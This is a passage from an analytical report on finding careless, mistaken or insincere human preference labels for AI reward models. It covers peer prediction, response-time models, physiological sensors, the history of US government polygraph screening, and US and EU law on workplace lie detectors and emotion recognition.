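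The table shows her average bonus if each person's honest judgment is right 90% of the time and the sides are random.

| What she does | Match on shared pair | Match on separate pairs | Average bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges carefully | 82% | 50% | +3.2 cents |
| Always clicks left | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Picks the answer she thinks is worse | 18% | 50% | −3.2 cents |
| Copies the same chatbot as her colleague | 100% | 50% | +5 cents |

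Annotators earn more by working carefully than by clicking at random, but they earn even more by copying the same chatbot. Two annotators who both choose the longer answer would also earn 5 cents. The scheme is even worse for an expert who expects 80% of her colleagues to pick the dangerous answer about ibuprofen, because the payment encourages her to pick it too, even though she knows it is wrong.

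A version called the Bayesian truth serum is designed to correct this by also asking people to predict how others will answer, and rewarding answers that are more common than predicted. But it needs many people to judge the same pair, and most pairs get only one label.

Peer prediction discourages bad labels but doesn't identify them, and a large enough bribe can defeat it. In the example, each falsified label costs the annotator 6.4 cents on average, so a company can still buy her labels by paying her more than that for each one.

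### Why strong preferences are fast

The *drift-diffusion model* is the usual explanation for how response time relates to preference. In it, an annotator gathers evidence as she compares two answers. The evidence moves up and down at random but tends to drift towards the answer she prefers, and she decides when it reaches a threshold. A stronger preference makes the drift faster, so she usually decides sooner.

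Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, give the formulas. If *r* is the difference in reward between answers A and B, and *a* is the threshold, then

$$P(A)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-2ar}}, \qquad \text{average decision time}=\frac{a\tanh(ar)}{r}$$

When the answers are equally good, the average time is *a*². The first formula is the Bradley-Terry formula with the reward difference multiplied by 2*a*.

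According to *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024), someone with a lower threshold decides faster but less consistently, so a fast choice is ambiguous. The next table shows this, assuming that a careful annotator takes 10 seconds on average to choose between two equally good answers and that a hasty annotator has half the careful one's threshold.

| Annotator and pair | Chance of choosing A | Average decision time |
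|---|---|---|
| Careful, equal answers | 50% | 10 seconds |
| Careful, warfarin pair | 90% | 7.3 seconds |
| Careful, clearer pair | 99% | 4.3 seconds |
| Careful, obvious pair | 99.98% | 2.3 seconds |
| Hasty, warfarin pair | 75% | 2.3 seconds |

An average of 2.3 seconds per answer could mean that the annotator is almost certain or that she is wrong a quarter of the time. To find out which, a developer can give her planted pairs of varying difficulty. Her fast answers probably reflect certainty if she slows down on the hard pairs, and carelessness if she is fast on all of them.

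The model covers only the time spent deciding. Reading two 200-word answers takes about 100 seconds at 240 words a minute, so small differences in reading speed could hide a three-second difference in decision time. The developer can still be sure that someone who chose after three seconds didn't read both answers.

Real labels also show that faster work isn't always worse. The students who labeled tweets sped up from about 20 seconds per tweet to under 9. But Abdulmumin and colleagues found that the students spent almost the same time on tweets they agreed about as on tweets they disagreed about.

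### Using response times in reward learning

Most researchers who use response times want to measure how strong a preference is. Strength is hard to learn from choices when nearly everyone prefers the same answer, because a developer needs many labels to distinguish 99% agreement on a pair from 99.9%. The average decision times for two such pairs differ noticeably. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* combined times with choices in simulations based on three real datasets, and found people's favourite option more reliably than with choices alone. The times helped mainly when preferences were strong.

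Sawarni and colleagues extended this idea to neural-network reward models. They proved that, for simple reward functions, the error from choices alone grows exponentially as preferences get stronger, while the error with response times grows much more slowly. Their most realistic test used a public collection of about 500,000 AI-generated images, with both choices and response times simulated from the drift-diffusion model. Their method estimated rewards more accurately than one that used only choices, but the test shows how much response times help if people behave as the model predicts.

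Kaufmann and colleagues needed less data when they simulated response times, but real response times didn't improve the reward model when they tried their method on MultiPref, a dataset of text comparisons by 227 crowdworkers. This may be because the workers also had to rate the strength of their preferences and give reasons, which made their response times longer and harder to interpret. Using agreement among the four annotators of each pair instead of response times raised the score on RewardBench 2, a standard test, by 3 percentage points, and matched the ordinary method's score with about 30% fewer pairs.

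Response times may also help when annotators have different preferences. Suppose 60 people slightly prefer answer B and 40 strongly prefer A. B wins the vote, even though the average preference may favour A. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that choices and response times together can recover the average preference, even if each person is anonymous and gives only one label. Their method did better than using choices alone on simulated data and on a real dataset of choices between sooner and later rewards. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that a model can't always adapt to new people's preferences from choices alone, but can if it also has their response times.

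Echenique and colleagues' main method assumes that everyone has the same threshold. Careless annotators would violate that assumption. In the example above, the formula would give a label made in 2.3 seconds about eight times the weight of one made in 7.3 seconds. If the fast label came from someone who barely looked at the answers, the method would treat her carelessness as a very strong preference. A developer using response times this way should remove careless labels first.

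### Testing what a sensor adds

Behavioural checks leave several gaps that a sensor might fill:

| Check | Slip | Careless label | Honest mistake | Unsettled preference | Insincere label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated items | If that pair comes up again | If she clicks at random | No | Yes | If she lies inconsistently |
| Reworded items | If that pair comes up again | If she clicks at random | If the wording misled her | Yes | If she lies inconsistently |
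| Planted questions | On planted pairs only | Unless she recognises them | On topics they cover | No | Unless she recognises them |
| Agreement with others | Yes | Yes | If most others know better | Hard to tell from a difference in taste | If the others are honest |
| Runs of identical labels | No | If she keeps clicking one side | No | No | No |
| Peer prediction | No | Discourages it | No | No | Discourages it, unless a bribe is larger |
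| Response time | No | If she was too fast to have read | No | Slow, but so are careful choices | No |

The planted-fault experiment proposed earlier could test whether a sensor fills these gaps. The program that looks for bad labels without the sensor should also use annotators' self-contradictions and their scores on planted questions, since developers can collect these cheaply. The researchers would then add the sensor data and measure how much the program improves on new people and new prompts. This improvement is the sensor's incremental validity.

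A sensor that works fairly well alone can add almost nothing to a check based on behaviour. Suppose behaviour alone gives an accuracy index of 0.75, and the sensor alone gives 0.67, the earlier estimate for a single polygraph comparison. If their errors are unrelated and their scores are normally distributed, the combined index is 0.79. At a threshold that flags 15% of good labels, adding the sensor raises the share of bad labels caught from 47% to 54%. But if the two scores have a correlation of 0.5 within the good labels and within the bad ones, for example because difficult pairs affect both scores, the combined index stays at about 0.75.

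As in the EEG experiments, the researchers also need a control with meaningless sensor data. Kaufmann and colleagues ran a similar control by giving their method random information about preference strength. The method still beat their main choices-only baseline on held-out MultiPref data, apparently because the training method itself reduced overfitting, but it had no such advantage on RewardBench 2. For a sensor, the researchers could shuffle each annotator's readings among her labels. If the shuffled readings help as much as the real ones, the improvement doesn't come from information about individual labels.

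Existing comparisons give little reason to expect physiological signals to improve much on behavioural checks. Eye tracking was barely better than response time at predicting confidence in choices between images, and mouse movements were more useful than webcam gaze for predicting preferences between AI answers. A master's thesis by Mortágua (2025), *Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning*, comes closer to testing whether information about annotators' state adds to behavioural checks. Choosing annotators by their past accuracy, mood and fatigue led to fewer errors than choosing them by past accuracy alone. But the annotators were simulated, and the simulation was designed so that mood and fatigue affected performance, so the result doesn't show that measuring real people's mood or fatigue would help.

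Sensors are most likely to help where behavioural checks are weakest. Most pairs get only one label, so the developer has no second answer to compare it with. A sensor records something about every label, including these. Gaze can also help explain a fast answer by showing whether the annotator looked at both texts before choosing.

Gaze data could also expose workers who recognise planted questions. If an annotator reads the planted pairs closely but barely glances at the others, her gaze will show the difference even if she answers every planted question correctly. Response times might show it too, unless she leaves each ordinary pair on the screen for a minute while she does something else. She would have to keep moving her eyes over the text to hide the difference in the gaze data as well.

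## What screening programmes and the law show about use on workers

Annotators would have to work under a filter every day, and their pay might depend on what it flags. US government agencies have long screened employees and job applicants with polygraphs, so their experience gives some idea of what would happen.

### The Department of Energy's programme

The US Department of Energy runs the laboratories that design the country's nuclear weapons. In March 1999, after intelligence suggested that China had stolen weapons secrets, the department began its first polygraph screening programme, with about 800 people. The Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2009) describes how the programme grew. In autumn 1999, Congress ordered tests for 13,000 people. The energy secretary replied that 800 would be enough, but in 2000 Congress extended the requirement to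 about 20,000. Cumming (2003), an earlier version of the same report, puts the number at about 16,000 after the department removed overlapping categories.

Examiners asked about espionage, sabotage, terrorism, leaks and unauthorised foreign contacts. Many of the laboratories' scientists disliked the tests. Cumming quotes a panel of experts that found the polygraph useful as one tool among several, but thought it would not work until the people being tested accepted it. The panel noted that the polygraph is not the kind of precise, reliable technique scientists are most comfortable with.

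Congress told the department to take account of the review it had commissioned from the National Research Council. The council concluded that polygraph screening forced the department to choose between wrongly accusing too many loyal employees and missing too many serious threats. It judged the polygraph too inaccurate for any federal agency to rely on in screening staff.

The department kept the programme anyway. In April 2003, the energy secretary cited the war in Iraq and the threat of terrorism, and said that a failed test only triggered further investigation. Most public comments on this decision were critical.

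In 2006, the Department of Energy's *Counterintelligence Evaluation Regulations* ended general polygraph screening. Officials now first review an employee's security file and other information the department holds. They require a test only if this review raises questions about foreign connections, another agency asks for a test, they are investigating a specific incident, or the employee is selected at random. The Congressional Research Service reports that these changes cut the number of people subject to testing to between 2,000 and 2,500. The department may not punish anyone or deny them access to information because of a test result alone.

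A developer could use sensors in the same way, checking everyone's labels with cheap behavioural tests and keeping sensors for annotators who gave reason for concern. Bad labels would then be more common among the labels checked by sensor, so a larger share of the sensor's flags would be correct.

### Few failures at the Pentagon, many at the border

The Defense Department has recently moved towards wider polygraph testing. In October 2025, a Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) described a draft plan for random tests in the defense secretary's office and the Joint Staff, which together employ more than 5,000 people. Former officials and attorneys saw the plan as an attempt to scare staff, according to The Independent.

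In the summer of 2026, the department used polygraphs to try to find out who had told journalists about US weapons stockpiles. AFP's *Top US military officials face lie-detectors in hunt over leaked munitions data* (2026) cites a report that about 50 members of the Joint Staff had to take the test. CBS News' *Top military officials faced polygraphs over leaks of sensitive information* (2026) says examiners tested several dozen people, including combatant commanders. Two of its sources said nobody failed the questions about leaking.

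That result may reflect the threshold more than the officials' honesty. If 40 truthful people each had a 15% chance of failing, all 40 would pass less than 0.2% of the time. The examiners must therefore have used a more lenient threshold, cleared people who reacted at first, or had a much more accurate test than the research suggests. In either of the first two cases, a leaker could easily have passed too. Drawing on 27 years at the CIA, O'Neill (2026) warns in *The Pentagon is using polygraphs to hunt leakers* that the tests can seem more certain than they are.

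Congress has required Customs and Border Protection (CBP) to test applicants for law enforcement jobs since 2010, and CBP reports very different results. The table compares its failure rate with older results from other agencies. The first two rows come from the National Research Council, and the others from Fox News, which cites an Associated Press investigation.

| People tested | Result |
|---|---|
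| Defense Department, counterintelligence tests, reported in 2001 | 3% reacted significantly or disclosed something substantive |
| FBI staff, after the discovery of a spy, 2002 | Under 1% had results that examiners couldn't resolve |
| FBI and Secret Service applicants, 2017 | Under 35% failed |
| Drug Enforcement Administration applicants, 2017 | 36% failed |
| CBP applicants, 2017 | 65% failed |

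These rates don't show how accurate the tests were, because nobody knows how many of the people who failed had lied. The agencies also ask different questions and attract different applicants. CBP's commissioner at the time said its failure rate was too high, but attributed this mainly to the agency not attracting the applicants it wanted, according to the investigation as published in The Durango Herald. One applicant described two sessions that lasted a total of eight hours.

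*Most Complaints about CBP's Polygraph Program Are Ambiguous or Unfounded* (2018), an audit by the inspector general of CBP's parent department, DHS, largely supported the agency but recommended better quality control and complaint review. An ambiguous complaint may still be justified, because an honest applicant usually cannot prove that the test was wrong.

GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported in 2024 that pass rates generally improved after CBP changed its process, for example by revising its restrictions on past marijuana use. FedManager's *CBP Still Not Meeting Hiring Goals Despite Changes* reports that the rate rose from 25% to 40%. A rule about marijuana doesn't change how well a polygraph detects lies, so if the revision contributed to the increase, some of the earlier failures must have reflected what applicants admitted or what the agency chose to ask about, not the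 accuracy of the recordings.

The National Research Council points out that a stricter threshold makes sense when little is lost by wrongly rejecting someone, and that the government loses less by rejecting a would-be baggage screener than by rejecting a nuclear physicist. A developer with many applicants for annotation work may reason the same way. But an honest annotator who loses the work would be harmed just as much, however easily the developer could replace her.

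### Honest answers to a fake machine

The best argument for using a weak sensor is that people may answer more honestly if they believe it works. In 1971, the psychologists Edward Jones and Harold Sigall described a way to test this with a fake lie detector, a method they called the *bogus pipeline*. Researchers attach a participant to an impressive machine and tell her it can read her real attitudes. To convince her, they have it "detect" answers that she gave earlier on a form and that they have secretly read. They then ask her to predict what the machine will show about her views on a sensitive subject.

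Sigall and Page (1971), in *Current Stereotypes*, used the bogus pipeline method with white American students. Those attached to the machine described Black people more negatively than those who simply gave ratings. Roese and Jamieson (1993), in *Twenty Years of Bogus Pipeline Research*, combined 31 published reports and found that the method reliably reduced socially desirable answers.

Most researchers using this method couldn't check whether the answers were true, so they inferred that the less flattering answers were more honest. That inference is plausible but not certain, since some participants may have given the answers they thought the machine was expected to produce. The National Research Council found no evidence that people confess more readily when tested with a real polygraph than with a fake one.

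Even a slight belief in the sensor could deter an annotator who lies for money. Suppose a company pays her 50 cents for each false label, and she would lose $1,000 in future earnings if the developer dismissed her. If she cares only about money, she will stop once she believes that each false label carries more than a 1 in 2,000 chance of dismissal, regardless of how accurate the sensor really is.

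It would be difficult to keep annotators believing that the sensor can detect false labels. A participant in an experiment encounters the fake machine once, while an annotator who works with the sensor for weeks can submit a few false labels and see whether anything happens. The developer could make the threat credible by dismissing people the sensor flags, but if the sensor is weak, most of the people dismissed would be honest, and their colleagues would learn that honesty offers little protection. The National Research Council expects that evidence against a technique's validity will "surely undercut its utility" in the long run.

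A developer might avoid an outright lie by staying vague. The National Research Council thinks deterrence is probably stronger when people don't know the exact threshold, and weaker when they know that nobody fails. It also considers random tests a better deterrent than predictable ones, and the Department of Energy gave this as its reason for keeping random tests in 2006. But the Council was struck by how little scientific evidence it found on what makes screening deter people.

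A developer can also deter false labels by telling annotators that experts will review a random sample of their work. This requires no sensor or deception, and an annotator who knows how the check works still can't predict which labels the experts will review.

Deterrence affects only some kinds of bad label. A careless annotator might start reading both answers if she thought the sensor could detect when she hadn't. But deterrence can't prevent honest mistakes, because the annotator is already reporting what she believes. An annotator with an unsettled preference has no hidden opinion to disclose, and the sensor might lead her to choose whichever answer she thinks she is expected to like.

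### What screening costs an organisation

The National Research Council lists lower morale and productivity, the loss of skilled staff, and a false sense of security among the drawbacks of polygraph screening. It also mentions the cost of investigating the many innocent people who fail, and the effect on their civil liberties.

A commission on FBI security, cited by the National Research Council, reported that the CIA once had several hundred cases in which examiners couldn't resolve a failed polygraph test. The officers were in practice suspended, some for years, with "a devastating effect on morale". A second commission found severe morale problems at the Department of Energy's laboratories and recommended using the polygraph only sparingly for screening.

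An annotation company could quickly build up a similar backlog. If it withheld payment for each flagged label until someone reviewed the label, honest annotators would wait for money they had earned. If it paid them but stopped giving them work, they would be in much the same position as the CIA officers.

Some people leave, and others never apply. When the Associated Press investigated CBP in 2017, about 2,000 of the agency's jobs were vacant, and its reporters considered the polygraph a big reason. GAO's *CBP Recruitment, Hiring, and Retention* reports that the agency spent about $41 million on marketing and advertising in 2023, roughly three times as much as in earlier years, but that the Border Patrol still missed its staffing targets. FedManager counts twelve steps in the hiring process, so the polygraph is only one possible cause of the shortfall.

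The annotators who leave may be the ones an employer most needs. A pharmacist who can spot a dangerous answer about warfarin has other ways to earn money, and may not want electrodes on her fingers while she works. A student with fewer options is more likely to accept them. A filter meant to improve the labels could therefore leave the developer with annotators who have less expertise and make more honest mistakes.

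The National Research Council worried most about false security. After hearing from polygraph and counterintelligence officials at several agencies, its committee concluded that many of them treated a person who passed as "cleared". It judged that Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for years, would probably have passed three lenient polygraph tests over 15 years, even without countermeasures. In annotation, a developer who trusted every unflagged label might cut back on planted questions and expert review.

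CBS News' *Not Close Enough For Government Work* reports that Stephen Fienberg, who chaired the committee, made the same point about neglecting other precautions when he presented its report. Frank Horvath, a professor of criminal justice, objected that the polygraph's errors were no reason to give it up, because agencies had no other way to catch a spy. His objection has less force for annotation, because a developer has every label and can ask an expert about any of them, whereas a spy's employer may have no record of the betrayal.

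### The US law on lie detectors

All of these agencies could test people because they are part of the government. The Employee Polygraph Protection Act (1988) prohibits most private employers, including ordinary annotation companies, from using lie detectors on employees and applicants. As the Department of Energy explains, the law exempts governments testing their own employees and lets the federal government test certain contractors, including those in the intelligence agencies or with access to top secret information.

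The Act's definition of a lie detector covers polygraphs, voice stress analysers and any similar mechanical or electrical device whose results are used to give a "diagnostic opinion regarding the honesty or dishonesty of an individual". The definition therefore depends on how an employer uses a device as well as what it measures. A skin conductance sensor that flags labels as insincere would probably qualify, because a label records what the annotator says she prefers, and flagging it as insincere means judging that she didn't tell the truth.

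A developer could argue that the filter judges labels and not people, especially if nobody looked at how many flags each annotator received. Using the flags to dismiss an annotator would weaken that argument. The argument would be stronger for a sensor that detected only slips, since pressing the wrong key isn't dishonest. A gaze tracker that checks whether an annotator read both answers is an intermediate case, because it measures attention but the developer might use it to accuse her of lying about having done the work.

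Making the sensor voluntary wouldn't solve the problem, because the Act forbids employers even to request or suggest a lie detector test. Workers also can't waive their rights under the Act except in a settlement of a legal claim. An employer who pretended to have a working lie detector could also be suggesting a test. The Act protects employees and job applicants, but many annotators work as independent contractors. Whether they count as contractors depends on how they work as well as on what their contract says.

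The Act does allow private employers to use a polygraph to investigate a specific loss, such as theft, if they reasonably suspect an employee who had access to the property. A developer who learned that someone had bribed an annotator to favour a painkiller might try to use this exemption. The test must last at least 90 minutes, and the employer needs other evidence before dismissing anyone. The exemption covers only instruments that record the heart and circulation, breathing and skin conductance together, so a headset or an eye tracker alone wouldn't qualify.

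### Emotion, fatigue and attention in EU law

The European Union's AI Act (2024) bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban took effect in February 2025. The reasons given in the Act's preamble include doubts about the science, since people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and the imbalance of power between employers and workers.

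The preamble lists happiness, anger, shame and similar states as emotions, but excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue. The European Commission's guidelines on prohibited practices (2025) apply this distinction and accept systems that detect fatigue in pilots and drivers. They also allow software that tracks where students look during an online exam, because it doesn't infer an emotion. But they treat using emotion recognition to infer students' interest and attention as prohibited.

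By the same reasoning, a developer could probably use a webcam to check whether an annotator had looked at both answers, but not to infer from her face that she was bored. The developer also couldn't easily rely on the safety exception by arguing that better labels make AI systems safer. Under the guidelines, the exception covers only health and life, not general monitoring of stress at work.

The guidelines also limit the ban to emotions inferred from biometric data, which in this Act means data about physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. This includes how a person types but not what they write. Software that infers frustration from an annotator's typing rhythm could therefore break the law, even without a special sensor.

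The Act is less clear about detecting insincerity. It defines an emotion recognition system as one that infers "emotions or intentions", but the ban itself mentions only emotions. An intention to deceive isn't obviously an emotion, but a filter that detects insincerity through fear or guilt would have to infer one. The Act lists polygraphs separately, as high-risk systems when police or border authorities use them, which suggests that its drafters didn't think the ban covered every lie detector.

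The Commission's original proposal for the 2026 amendments left the ban on inferring emotions unchanged. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the final amendments postponed the separate duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or later. These duties matter for annotation because the Act classes many systems that monitor or evaluate workers as high-risk, even when they don't infer emotions.

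The table applies the US and EU rules to several possible filters. Except in the clearest cases, its entries are likely readings of the texts, not settled law.

| Filter | US private employer | EU workplace |
|---|---|---|
| Skin conductance, to flag insincere labels | Probably a prohibited lie detector | Banned if it infers fear or guilt; otherwise unclear |
| EEG, to flag slips | Probably not a lie detector | Probably outside the ban |
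| Gaze, to check that she looked at both answers | Probably not, unless used to judge honesty | Probably outside the ban |
| Face or pupils, to detect fatigue | Probably not a lie detector | Outside the ban |
| Face, to detect boredom | Probably not a lie detector | Banned |

### Rules on the data, and consent when pay depends on it

Privacy laws apply to the recordings even when the filter itself is legal. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives special protection to health data and to biometric data used to identify someone. A developer who uses sweat or pupil readings only to check labels isn't identifying anyone, so the biometric rule may not apply. But months of heart recordings could reveal an illness, and the stricter rules for health data would then probably apply.

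Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (2008) is one of the strictest biometric laws in the United States. It requires written notice and a written release for data such as fingerprints, iris scans and scans of face geometry. It doesn't list skin conductance or brain activity. The law may cover a webcam gaze tracker if the software maps the annotator's face to find her eyes.

California and Colorado extended their privacy laws to neural data in 2024. California's definition covers measurements of the central or peripheral nervous system but excludes information inferred from non-neural data. EEG clearly qualifies. Skin conductance is harder to classify because peripheral nerves control sweating, but the electrodes measure the skin. California's law protects workers, whereas Colorado's excludes people acting as employees or job applicants.

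These laws differ in how much weight they give a worker's consent when she needs the job. Under the GDPR, consent must be free, and the European Data Protection Board's guidelines on consent (2020) describe this as unlikely for most uses of data at work, because a worker may fear the consequences of refusing. A developer would need another legal basis, such as a legitimate interest that outweighs the annotator's interests, and would have to explain why repeated questions and expert review weren't enough. The Illinois law, by contrast, accepts a written release that an employee signs as a condition of employment.

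To make consent meaningful, a developer could offer annotators the same work at the same pay without the sensor. But annotators who planned to submit false labels could also choose that option, so the developer would still need another way to check the work of everyone who refused the sensor.
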